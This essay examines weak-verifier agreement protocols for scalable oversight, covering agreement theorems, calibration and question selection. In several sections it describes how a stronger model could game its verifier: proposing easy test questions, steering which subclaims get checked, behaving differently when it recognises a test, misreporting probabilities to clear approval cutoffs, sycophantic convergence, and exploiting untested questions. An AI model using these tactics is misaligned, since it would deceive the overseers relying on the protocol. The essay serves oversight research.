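# Who selects the questions when a weaker verifier tries to agree with a stronger model

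## What is being agreed on, and who can choose the questions?

In a weak-verifier agreement protocol, a weak verifier questions a stronger model until the two give nearly the same probabilities to the possible answers. The verifier is a person, or a small AI system that the person trusts. The stronger model is a more capable AI system that nobody has grounds to trust in advance, and on many questions nobody can check its answers directly. The verifier has less knowledge or computing power, but must still decide how far to accept the model's probabilities. The term covers a family of designs, and no single published protocol has that name. These designs belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A close relative is consultancy, in which one AI tries to convince a judge that asks it questions. *On scalable oversight with weak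 LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studies consultancy with weaker language models standing in for the human judge.

The value of an agreement between the verifier and the model depends on which questions it covers. The verifier can draw a random sample from the model's real use, search for questions the model gets wrong, or let the model propose the questions. No experiment seems to have compared all three, so much of the evidence comes from related settings, such as debate between two AIs, or prover–verifier games, in which a strong model tries to convince a weaker checker.

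### Why probabilities and not just answers

Two parties can give the same answer for different reasons, and a bare "yes" doesn't show whether they did. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a small puzzle in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. Three coin flips each come out as +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability that the right answer is "yes" is 0.50, plus 0.20 times the first flip, plus 0.15 times the product of the first two, plus 0.10 times the product of all three.

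Suppose the flips are +1, −1, +1. Alice cannot work out either product, so she reports 0.70. Bob infers the first flip from her number, combines it with his own and reports 0.55. Alice then infers Bob's flip and arrives at 0.45, which changes the answer to "no", the best answer given everything the pair knows. If they had exchanged only answers, Alice would have said "yes" and Bob would have replied "yes" whichever way his flip had come out, because his number would have been either 0.85 or 0.55. Alice would have learned nothing, and they would have stayed at "yes". With these weights, exchanging answers alone leads to the wrong action a quarter of the time.

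The puzzle assumes that both parties report honestly and calculate perfectly. Shi and colleagues also gave pairs of language-model agents a maze, with half of the map visible to each. Stating probabilities in text worked about as well as exchanging bare moves, or worse, for three of the four models, and helped the fourth only a little. A correction fitted on mazes with known solutions at least doubled the mean success rate after four rounds. Stating probabilities therefore helps little unless the numbers are reliable. The paper models two ways they can be unreliable. A report can be too extreme or too mild, or it can shift towards whatever the other party said last, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy seems worse in an agreement protocol because it closes the gap between two numbers without conveying any information.

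Some models are designed to output only probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, describes a system trained to give Bayesian probabilities for statements in ordinary language.

### One exchange on one question

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a doctor and a diagnostic model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor has observed how the patient reacts to touch, which is hard to encode as input to the model.

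The model predicts first, giving appendicitis a probability of 0.80 (the figures in this exchange are invented). The doctor, who has pressed on the abdomen and found little tenderness, answers 0.40. The model treats that low number as evidence of something it cannot see and moves to 0.60. The doctor moves to 0.57. The protocol stops when two successive predictions differ by at most a tolerance ε, here 0.05, at which point the parties have reached ε-agreement. Afterwards both learn the true outcome, and the next patient arrives.

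Agreement theorems give conditions under which such an exchange must end. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* analyses the exchange for two ideal reasoners with the same prior beliefs.

A fixed tolerance works badly for some questions. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) imagine two experts who put the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻². Their estimates differ by less than 0.01, well within ε, but the second expert thinks the catastrophe is a hundred million times as likely as the first does.

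### Agreement is not truth

Exact agreement can be worthless even when both parties are honest and careful. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, Alice and Bob each receive one random bit and are asked whether the bits differ. Each alone can only answer with a probability of ½, so they agree before either has spoken, even though their two bits together determine the answer.

A verifier can also come to agree with stronger models on a wrong answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a weak judge read a discussion between two stronger models, the consultants, who started from different answers and tried to settle which was right. When the consultants converged, the judge GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer in 363 of 365 cases for one pair of models and in all 242 for the other. One consultant always started with the right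 answer, because the experiment kept only questions on which exactly one consultant had it. Judges still ended up right only 62.1% of the time on average, and less than 40% of the time for one pair on the hardest benchmark. Debate did worse overall, at 49.2%. Jiang and colleagues call a consensus on the wrong answer an agreement trap.

The consultants' stated confidence gave little indication of whether they were right. The paper converts "high" confidence to 0.75 and scores it by squared error, so a confident consultant scores about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The measured averages were about 0.10 for moves to the right answer and 0.50 for moves to the wrong one, so the consultants were mostly confident either way. This result generalizes only to a limited extent, because the judge adopted answers rather than probabilities and the paper assumes that consultants argue in good faith.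 A model with a reason to mislead would presumably do more damage.

Some proposals directly target the verifier's settled opinion. In Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, one model learns to predict what a person will end up believing, while another searches for the argument that would move the person furthest from that prediction. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing. A stable prediction means that no available argument would change the person's mind much. Hubinger concedes that false arguments might convince people better than true ones, and a commenter worries that a settled opinion may still be wrong. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models that trade on a proposition until its price settles, and the same worry applies there.

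Incentives can distort a model's reports. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an agent whose probability report earns an accuracy score and also decides whether someone approves an action. The agent has reason to report truthfully only if approval rises linearly with the reported probability, and they prove that the best approval rule is never linear when perfect screening is possible. A verifier that accepts every report above a cutoff therefore gives the model a reason to misreport its probabilities. A well-placed cutoff can still sort agents as if their true beliefs were visible, but the verifier should then not treat the reports as honest probabilities.

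### Why a verdict needs a question distribution

The usual way to test whether the verifier was right to adopt a probability is to check calibration over a stated set of questions. Answers given probability 0.7, for example, should turn out correct about 70% of the time. A single outcome is nearly useless for this because a forecast of 0.7 is compatible with either a yes or a no.

The phrase "over a stated set of questions" is important there. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of cases, so the forecast for a case has to match how often the outcome occurs in that case's group. Coarse groups make this easy to satisfy. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated when all days are in one group, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.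 The same paper notes that people are typically not good at calibrated confidence statements, so a human verifier's own numbers need checking as well.

The claim that the verifier and the model agree to within 0.05 is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the questions and how often each kind comes up. Those frequencies are the question distribution. In statistical terms, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) states that error on a test set estimates the expected error on new cases from the same population, provided that the test data are independent of the model. The paper's example of a violation is training on the test data. A model that writes its own test questions would seem to violate the condition too.

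The maze experiment shows how the distribution of questions can affect a result unnoticed. Every maze ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so 97% of correct moves went down or right. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for "up" or "left" did about as well as the fitted correction. Much of that model's improvement therefore came from the mazes' direction and would probably vanish on mazes that run the other way. For GPT-5, the fitted correction did slightly better than the crude rule, so it had learned something beyond the mazes' direction.

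### Three sources of questions, three yardsticks

Deployment sampling means drawing questions at random from those the model receives in real use. Verifier-chosen questions are ones the verifier picks to expose errors or disagreement. Model-proposed questions come from the stronger model.

Take some numbers invented for illustration. In deployment, 95% of questions are routine and 5% are hard. After talking a routine question through, the two parties' probabilities differ by 0.02. On a hard one they still differ by 0.40. The mean gap under deployment sampling is

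$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.019 + 0.020 = 0.039.$$

| Source of questions | Mix tested | Mean gap | Questions within ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment sampling | 95% routine, 5% hard | 0.039 | 95% |
| Verifier-chosen | hard only | 0.40 | none |
| Model-proposed | routine only | 0.02 | all |

The model is the same in every row. If the rule is that the mean gap must stay below 0.05, the model passes under deployment sampling and under its own proposals, but fails badly when the verifier chooses the questions. No question in the example has a gap near the average of 0.039, and one question in twenty accounts for slightly more than half of that average.

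Manipulation means shaping the question set, or behaviour on it, so that the model gets a better verdict than it deserves. A model that proposes the questions can lower the measured gap from 0.039 to 0.02 without improving. Random sampling prevents the model from choosing the questions, but a model that can recognise a test may still act differently during it. Selection by the verifier distorts the gap in the opposite direction, giving 0.40, about ten times the deployment mean. Anyone who takes that figure as an estimate of everyday performance will reject a model that is mostly fine.

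Coverage is the share of the questions that matter in use about which the tested set gives evidence. Counted by traffic, the routine-only set covers 95% of use and the hard-only set covers 5%, which makes the model's proposals look rather good. But if a mistake on a routine question wastes a minute and a mistake on a hard one kills a patient, weighting the questions by harm reverses the ranking. A coverage figure always depends on a judgement about stakes, which sampling cannot supply.

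Exploitation is gaining from errors or disagreements on questions that the protocol left untested. If the model passes a test on routine questions and the verifier then trusts it everywhere, then on about fifty of every thousand questions in use, the verifier adopts a number that differs from its own by 0.40. This may improve the verifier's answers, since the stronger model may well be right, but the gap alone isn't enough to determine that. If the model is wrong on those fifty questions, each one is a chance to exploit the error, either for a model pursuing some aim of its own or for a user who has found the weak spot.

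### The question and the questions inside it

In most protocols, once the top-level question has been chosen, someone also decides which follow-up questions to ask about it, or which subclaims (smaller claims that support the answer) to break it into. One party can choose the top-level question and another can make this second choice.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe an organiser who reviews a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The claim stays fixed, and the organiser picks which speaker and room requirements to check against the records. If the organiser picks one of J requirements uniformly at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies. If the organiser instead follows up on whatever the model's last answer brought to mind, the model influences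 what gets checked. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the limit on false passes to hold however the dialogue has gone. One way to ensure this is to fix, before each round, the probability of making a random check.

The guarantee is worst-case, meaning that it limits the chance of accepting any particular false claim. An average-case guarantee would cover only most questions drawn from some distribution. For the worst-case guarantee to hold, each application has to supply a limit on false passes and a limit on how often the human gets a check wrong. This is easy for a schedule because its requirements form a complete list that anyone can look up, but few of the questions people would want to put to a stronger model come with such a list.

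Jiang and colleagues chose the top-level questions themselves, by filtering for disagreement, but let the consultants name the crux, the disputed premise or step that explained their disagreement. In debate, too, the debaters may decide which subclaim to examine. So even if a verifier draws every top-level question at random from deployment, the stronger model can still decide most of what anyone examines.

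## What do agreement theorems promise, and for which questions?

Agreement theorems state when two parties who know different things must end up with nearly the same probabilities. They are the main reason to expect an agreement protocol to finish. The set of questions each theorem covers varies a good deal.

### Aumann's theorem and the shared prior

The economist Robert Aumann proved the first of these theorems in 1976. It concerns two ideal Bayesians, reasoners who begin with a probability for every possible state of the world (their prior) and update it correctly as they learn. The two start with the same prior but see different evidence. If their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, meaning that both know the two numbers, both know that both know them, and so on, then the two numbers must be equal. Neither has to know what evidence the other has seen, because their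 shared prior includes probabilities for the evidence the other might have.

Real conversations don't go the way agreement theorems describe. In an example from *The Complexity of Agreement*, Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If both are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, the same as her own. He might end up at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

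The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of a common prior. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) considers this assumption very strong for people working with AI systems, and unlikely to hold even between two people. A weak verifier and a stronger model have learned from different material by different methods, so I see little reason to assume they share a prior.

### Aaronson's bound on the conversation

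Aumann's theorem puts no limit on how long the parties must talk. Aaronson supplied one. He analysed the standard protocol of the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in which the two parties take turns announcing their current probability. Write D for the shared prior, ω for the true state of the world, and A(ω) and B(ω) for the numbers the two parties hold in that state. They agree within ε with probability at least 1−δ when

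$$\Pr_{\omega \sim D}\big[\,|A(\omega) - B(\omega)| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le \delta.$$

Aaronson proved that they reach this point after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This bound doesn't depend on how much either party knows, even though exchanging all their knowledge could take arbitrarily long.

The proof uses the average, over the prior, of the square of a party's stated probability. Better-informed parties give numbers closer to 0 and 1, which raises this average. When Bob hears Alice's number and replies, the average for his replies exceeds the average for her numbers by exactly the mean squared gap between her number and his reply. If that gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the average rises by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such steps.

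The probability δ is measured over the shared prior D. If each state ω is a case that somebody might ask about, then D is the question distribution, and the parties themselves supply it. Aaronson finds it difficult to prove anything when the shared prior doesn't match reality, because the real cases could all be ones that both parties think vanishingly unlikely. He also conjectures that for some problems, agreement on every state would take a conversation whose length grows with the amount the parties know. So the theorem guarantees only that both parties enter the conversation expecting to agree. This is of little help to a verifier who worries about rare disasters, because the guarantee would still formally hold if both parties shared a mistaken estimate of how rare they are.

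### Agreement from a track record

Collina and colleagues replaced the shared prior with a track record. The earlier exchange between the doctor and the diagnostic model followed their protocol, in which one question arrives each day. After the parties agree, they learn the true answer, and on later days they can use that answer and everything either has said.

The theorem requires both parties to satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. Take all the days on which the conversation reached its fourth round, the model had just said 0.80, and the verifier replied 0.60. The verifier meets the condition if the answer turned out to be "yes" on 60% of those days, and if the same match holds for every other round and pair of numbers. The model must meet the same condition in its own rounds. In symbols, for every round k and every pair of values v and v′,

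$$\sum_{t \in T_k} \mathbf{1}[p_t = v]\;\mathbf{1}[q_t = v']\;(v - y_t) = 0.$$

Here T_k is the set of days that reach round k, p_t is the speaker's number in that round, q_t is the other party's number just before it, and y_t is the true answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In practice the condition only has to hold approximately, with similar numbers grouped together. It is much weaker than ideal reasoning, because a Bayesian with a correct prior would be calibrated given the entire conversation, while this condition requires calibration given only the last two numbers.

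Shi and colleagues tested whether a correction needs to use the other party's number. They trained small neural networks to solve mazes together, then distorted the probabilities the networks passed to each other. A correction that used only the current number repaired much of the damage from miscalibrated confidence, but its remaining errors built up from round to round. When they also pulled each report towards the previous one, a correction that used both numbers recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

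If both parties are conversation-calibrated, then on at least a fraction 1−δ of days they reach ε-agreement within 1/(ε²δ) rounds, provided there are enough days. The argument again tracks squared error. Suppose the model says 0.80, the verifier replies 0.60, and the answer is "yes" on 60 of 100 such days. The average squared errors are

$$\text{model: } 0.6 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4 \times 0.8^2 = 0.28, \qquad \text{verifier: } 0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24.$$

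The difference is 0.04, the square of the gap between 0.80 and 0.60. Whenever a calibrated reply differs from the previous number by at least ε, the reply is more accurate by at least ε² on average. If more than a fraction δ of all days continue past a given round, that round lowers the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. The error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds can occur.

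For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this gives

$$\frac{1}{0.1^2 \times 0.1} = 1{,}000 \text{ rounds}.$$

That is a lot of rounds for a person to spend on one question, but it is a loose upper limit. A calibrated forecaster's average squared error is never above 0.25, so the same argument allows only about 250 more rounds after the verifier's first calibrated reply. Long conversations also reduce error. After k rounds, if at least a fraction δ of days have lasted that long, the average squared error is lower than that of either party's opening predictions by at least kε²δ. A hundred rounds would therefore lower it by at least 0.1.

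The number of days is a bigger obstacle. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into an approximately conversation-calibrated one. With that construction, the guarantee becomes 2/(ε²δ) rounds and requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is a billion questions, before any constant factor. Two programs might get through that many, but a human verifier won't. The theorem shows that nothing prevents agreement in principle, but its constants aren't suitable for planning.

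The limit on rounds depends on what the parties are trying to agree on. For a question with d possible outcomes, it grows by a factor of d. If the parties only need to agree on what to do, each can name its preferred action, and they can stop when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. The limit is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds in the example.

### Any sequence of questions, including a hostile one

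Collina and colleagues make no assumption about where the questions come from. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which extends that work, describes the source of each day's question and answer as an arbitrary adversary that can react to everything that has happened so far. The bound on rounds is therefore the same whether someone samples the questions from deployment, the verifier chooses them or the stronger model proposes them.

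The construction relies on a simple forecasting method by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that stays calibrated even when an adversary also picks the answers. Suppose the forecaster can state any probability in steps of 0.01. For each step, it keeps a tally of how far its past forecasts there have been too high or too low. It then finds two neighbouring values, say 0.60, where its forecasts have been too low, and 0.61, where they have been too high, and states either one. If the answer is "yes", it counts the forecast under 0.61, where a "yes" offsets the excess. If the answer is "no", it counts the forecast under 0.60, where a "no" offsets the shortfall. Whichever answer the adversary picks, a tally moves back towards zero, and the stated value is at most 0.01 away from the one it was counted under.

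This method needs no knowledge of the subject, which is a reason to doubt how much calibration alone can establish. In Collina and colleagues' construction, the model's knowledge enters only through its first prediction of the day. Its later numbers come from tallies sorted by what the other party last said. The definition also lets a party meet the condition by repeating a calibrated partner. If the answer is "yes" on 60% of the days when the model says 0.60, a verifier that always replies 0.60 is calibrated too, and the conversation ends immediately in agreement. The theorem's accuracy guarantee still holds even though the verifier has checked nothing, because the final number is no worse than either party's opening number.

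*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) also covers a sequence of conversations, but its guarantee is about rules that users write for how a collaboration should go. It gives an algorithm that provably enforces these rules over many conversations.

### The days left out, and the answers nobody has

The theorem limits how many days can end without quick agreement, but not which days, so they could be the ones that matter most. This is an inference from the form of the guarantee, since Collina and colleagues don't discuss stakes. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and δ is 0.1, so up to 100 may end without quick agreement. If a mistake on each of those 100 does a thousand times as much harm as a mistake on any of the other 900, they account for more than 99% of the total possible harm. An adversary who chooses the questions could arrange this, but it could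 also happen without one, because hard questions are often both consequential and slow to settle.

The verifier can at least see which days these are, because the gap between the two numbers remains, and it can then refuse to act or ask for help. Open disagreement is therefore less dangerous than confident agreement on a wrong answer, though a verifier that has to withhold judgement on every important question gains little from the stronger model. Lowering δ, the excepted share, from 10% to 0.1% raises the limit on rounds from 1,000 to 100,000 and multiplies the number of days needed by a million.

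The second limit, which seems to me more serious, is that both parties have to learn the true answer at the end of each day to correct their tallies. A doctor usually finds out whether the patient had appendicitis, but someone who asks a stronger model whether a large piece of software contains a hidden flaw may never find out. People need scalable oversight mostly for questions like the one about software.

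One way around this is to learn the correction on questions with known answers and then apply it to other questions. Shi and colleagues did this for language models. They fitted a correction on 100 mazes and tested it on 30 others, where it substantially reduced the measured error in conversation calibration for all four models. But all the mazes came from the same generator and had the same size and density of walls. Once the parties stop receiving answers, they are no longer protected against arbitrary sequences, and the result depends on how closely the new questions resemble the old ones.

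### How far agreement carries over to other questions

A short piece of probability shows how much resemblance is enough. Suppose the two parties disagree by more than ε on a fraction δ of questions drawn from a distribution P, and call the set of those questions S. Someone then uses the same two parties on questions from another distribution Q. If no question is more than w times as likely under Q as under P, then

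$$Q(S) = \sum_{x \in S} Q(x) \;\le\; w \sum_{x \in S} P(x) \;=\; w\,P(S) \;=\; w\delta.$$

If the disagreement rate is 1% and w = 20, the rate under the new distribution is at most 20%. It reaches 20% if every disagreement falls on a question that has become twenty times as common. For the same reason, average squared error can grow by at most a factor of w.

If the new distribution includes questions that were not in the test, no finite w exists. We can then only assume disagreement on all of the untested share and apply the bound to the rest. The earlier mix of 95% routine and 5% hard questions shows how lopsided the results are. In each row, the parties disagreed on 1% of the test questions.

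| Tested on | Used on | Share of use never tested | Disagreement in use at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mix | Hard questions only | none (w = 20) | 20% |
| Deployment mix | Routine questions only | none (w ≈ 1.05) | about 1.05% |
| Routine questions only | Deployment mix | 5% | 5.95% |
| Hard questions only | Deployment mix | 95% | 95.05% |

Testing on the full mix gives some guarantee for each part of it, but testing on only one part leaves the other without any. The 5.95% in the third row is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from hard questions, about which the test gave no evidence.

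The bound also quantifies Aaronson's worry about a wrong prior. If some states are actually up to w times as likely as the parties believed, the parties' chance of disagreeing rises from δ to at most wδ. If both give a disaster a one-in-a-billion chance and the true chance is one in a thousand, w is a million and the bound is useless.

The bound depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook. The parties must respond to a given question in the same way under both distributions, so the bound fails for a model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it. The parties must also stop adapting. If they keep receiving answers and correcting themselves, Collina and colleagues' theorem applies directly to the new sequence, but only after enough new days. A small gap also does not show whether calibration measured on one selection of questions holds on another.

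### When agreement also pools knowledge

The parties can agree on answers to the right questions and still fail to use all they know, as in the earlier example of the two random bits. Collina and colleagues (2025) study the conditions that rule this out.

The first part of their answer is a condition on the problem, which they call weak learning. Whenever a prediction rule in some class uses both parties' information and beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only Alice's information, or only Bob's, must also beat the constant guess, if only slightly. The two random bits violate this condition, because a rule that sees both bits is always right, while a rule that sees only one does no better than a coin toss.

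The second part demands more of the parties. On the days when the model output 0.80 and the verifier replied 0.60, calibration requires only that 60% of the answers be "yes". The stricter condition requires that no rule available to the verifier would have predicted the answers on those days better than 0.60 did. A verifier that merely repeats the model's number therefore fails whenever its own information could have improved that number. I think this is a far better requirement for oversight than calibration, because the verifier has to use its own information.

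When both parts hold, the parties' final predictions have a total squared error about as low as that of the best rule in the joint class. For example, two ideal Bayesians who reach agreement do at least as well as the best linear rule on their combined information, whatever their prior. But the comparison covers only the questions that came up. If a model chose a sequence on which no joint rule does much better than a constant guess, the parties would meet the standard even if their predictions were little better than that guess. The 2025 paper also gives a simpler method for questions drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution, and this version fits deployment sampling better.

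*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) weakens the first part. It measures a problem by its communication complexity, the number of bits the best possible conversation would need. Weak learning implies that this number is at most a constant, so a protocol for any problem of low communication complexity covers more cases. According to the paper, if ideal reasoners simply exchange what they expect the best action to be, they can need arbitrarily many bits even when a short conversation would do, and the value of the resulting agreement falls exponentially as the communication complexity rises.

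### What rare hazards cost

Without a common prior or revealed answers, the picture gets worse. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N parties who must agree on M objectives, starting from priors that differ by some distance ν. Write D for the number of possible states in a task. For two parties and one objective, his earlier paper guarantees agreement after a number of messages of order

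$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

Aaronson's bound had no D in it. The extra term is the cost of first building a common prior.

Nayebi also proves lower bounds on communication. Every protocol needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits on some problems. That is modest for a single objective and two parties, but it grows quickly as people add values they want a system to respect. For a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit shifts the parties' beliefs by a limited factor and the parties first build a common prior, the bound becomes MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), so the size of the task matters even for two parties.

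Nayebi notes that rare hazards enlarge D. If a task involves twenty things that may or may not go wrong, there are 2²⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million, and almost all of them are rare. A verifier that leaves them out gets a small D and an agreement that doesn't cover them. A large D can also make sampling impractical. In one family of protocols, where the parties estimate each other's beliefs by drawing samples, Nayebi constructs a case in which they need on the order of e^D samples before they can send their first message, and e^D is about 485 million when D = 20.

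Collina and colleagues also don't assume a common prior, yet their limit on rounds doesn't depend on D. The results don't conflict, because the parties in their protocol learn the true answer after every conversation, while those in Nayebi's never do. This feedback substitutes for a common prior. Nayebi's setting is more realistic for questions whose true answers are never learned.

Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people intended, is globally inevitable in large task spaces. I don't think his proofs show this. His lower bounds establish that hard cases exist, and the sampling result concerns one kind of protocol and one specially built pair of priors. The proofs do support the narrower claim that sampling evenly over a large space can miss the rare states where two parties differ.

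His practical advice still holds despite the objection. He recommends concentrating on the safety-critical slices of a task, searching them adversarially and giving each slice its own ε and δ. This would partly solve the problem of the excepted days. If δ is 0.1 across all questions, every exception can fall on the dangerous ones, but if the dangerous questions have their own δ of 0.1, at least nine in ten of them must end in agreement. Under Collina and colleagues' protocol, each slice would need its own long supply of questions with known answers, which is hardest to find for rare hazards. Someone also has to name the slices beforehand, so they won't include hazards that nobody has thought of.

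## How does selecting questions change measured calibration?

Changing the set of questions can greatly change a model's measured calibration, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. It is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. A tester who wants hard questions then keeps all 100 that the model got wrong and 100 of those it got right. On these 200 questions, the model's confidence is still 90% but its accuracy is only 50%, so it looks badly overconfident.

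### Choosing questions by the result

More generally, suppose a calibrated model gives probability p that its answer is right. The tester keeps each right answer with probability b and each wrong answer with probability a. Accuracy on the remaining questions, p′, then satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The selection multiplies the odds of being right by b/a at every confidence level. In the example, a is 1 and b is 1/9, so odds of nine to one become even odds. The same rule does more damage at moderate confidence than near certainty:

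| Stated confidence | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy after keeping every error and one right answer in nine |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 14% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

Keeping a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones hides overconfidence. If a model says 90% and is right half the time, a tester who keeps every right answer and one wrong answer in nine will find it calibrated. A tester who knows what fractions of the right and wrong answers were kept can correct for selection in either direction by reweighting, unless one of those fractions is zero. If only wrong answers are kept, accuracy is zero at every confidence level, whether or not the model was calibrated.

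### Choosing by topic, and multicalibration

Selecting questions by something visible in advance, such as topic or length, doesn't have to cause this problem. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are about history and half about chemistry. If the model is right on 90% of each, a tester can use any mix of the two and still measure 90%. But the model could also reach 90% overall by getting 98% right in history and 82% in chemistry. A tester who then asks only about chemistry will find it overconfident by eight points, which is a real fault in the model that doesn't show in the average.

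Multicalibration is the requirement that a predictor be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination in predictions about things like loan repayment or cancer. In simplified form, for every group S in the collection and every stated probability v,

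$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - v \mid x \in S,\; p(x) = v\,]\,\big| \le \alpha.$$

Here x is a question, p(x) is the stated probability that the answer is right, y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and α is the permitted error. The groups may overlap, so one question can belong to "chemistry", "long" and "asked by a student". The paper proves that for any collection of large groups, some predictor meets the condition and is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

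In an agreement protocol, the mix of topics can therefore change between testing and use without harming calibration, if the topics were among the groups. Conversation calibration, described in the previous section, gives similar protection because it groups cases by the two parties' latest numbers. So a verifier can select the cases where those numbers are far apart without making a conversation-calibrated party look miscalibrated.

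Multicalibration offers little for a rare hazard, because its groups have to be large. It also can't protect against selection by outcome. To be calibrated on the questions it gets wrong, the model would have to give each of its answers to them a probability of zero, which requires knowing which answers are wrong. A tester who knows more than the model can also make it miscalibrated on the selected questions without seeing its answers, by choosing questions whose true answers are surprising.

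### Random and selected questions in human experiments

By 1991, psychologists had about fifteen years of experiments in which people overestimated their own knowledge. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that much of this overconfidence came from the choice of questions. Someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger might use a cue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top division. In West Germany at the time, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A person who follows the cue and reports 91% confidence is therefore calibrated over all such pairs. But question writers favor exceptions. They will ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, rather than ask about Berlin and Rome.

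In the first experiment, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered two sets of two-option questions. For the random set, the researchers randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The selected set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. After each answer, the students stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%. The second experiment used 97 new students and 21 cities, and the researchers told the students explicitly that X% of the answers they gave X% confidence should be correct.

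| Experiment and set | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| First, random | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Second, selected | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| Second, random | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |

When students in the first experiment said they were certain, they were right 90.8% of the time on random questions and 72.4% on selected ones. Warning them about overconfidence did not change it, and offering a prize increased it slightly.

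The students also estimated how many of each block of 50 questions they had answered correctly. On the selected questions they were off by only about one on average, despite being overconfident about individual answers. On the random questions they underestimated their score by about nine. They seem to have known that quiz questions tend to be tricky, but they didn't apply this to single answers. A verifier could therefore learn more by also asking a person or model to predict their score on the whole set.

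### The hard–easy objection

In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the random set had been easier. The students got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect, so difficulty alone might explain the result. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence on representative but difficult questions about US states.

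Gigerenzer and colleagues had tested whether the difference in subject matter between the two sets explained the overconfidence. They picked 50 city questions that were as difficult as the general-knowledge questions, and overconfidence returned. Subject matter therefore wasn't responsible, but the result doesn't rule out Griffin and Tversky's explanation. Gigerenzer and colleagues measured difficulty by how many students had answered correctly, so they selected questions by outcome, and both explanations predict overconfidence on the resulting set.

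Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared 95 samples of people who had answered selected questions with 35 samples who had answered randomly drawn ones. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on selected questions and 72% on random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. Among hard sets of equal difficulty, with 65% correct on average, overconfidence was 10 points in the 29 selected samples and 5 points in the 12 random ones.

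Difficulty therefore accounts for part of the original difference but apparently not all of it. The evidence isn't experimental, since the studies differed in many ways. Juslin and colleagues also classed a set as selected whenever its report didn't describe random sampling, so some of those sets may have been close to random, which would make the measured difference too small. Hard sets still showed overconfidence even when their questions were randomly sampled.

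Some of the hard–easy effect is a product of the measurement. With two options, the confidence scale starts at 50%, so a person whose accuracy is close to 50% can hardly report too little confidence. Accuracy is also used to calculate both difficulty and overconfidence, so if bad luck lowers accuracy on a set of questions, the set looks harder and measured overconfidence rises by as much as accuracy fell. Juslin and colleagues corrected for this second problem by measuring difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other. In 17 random samples from their own laboratory, a 10-point drop in accuracy went with about 6 points more overconfidence before correction. Correcting for both problems reduced this to 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, though they warn that errors in the two corrections may add up.

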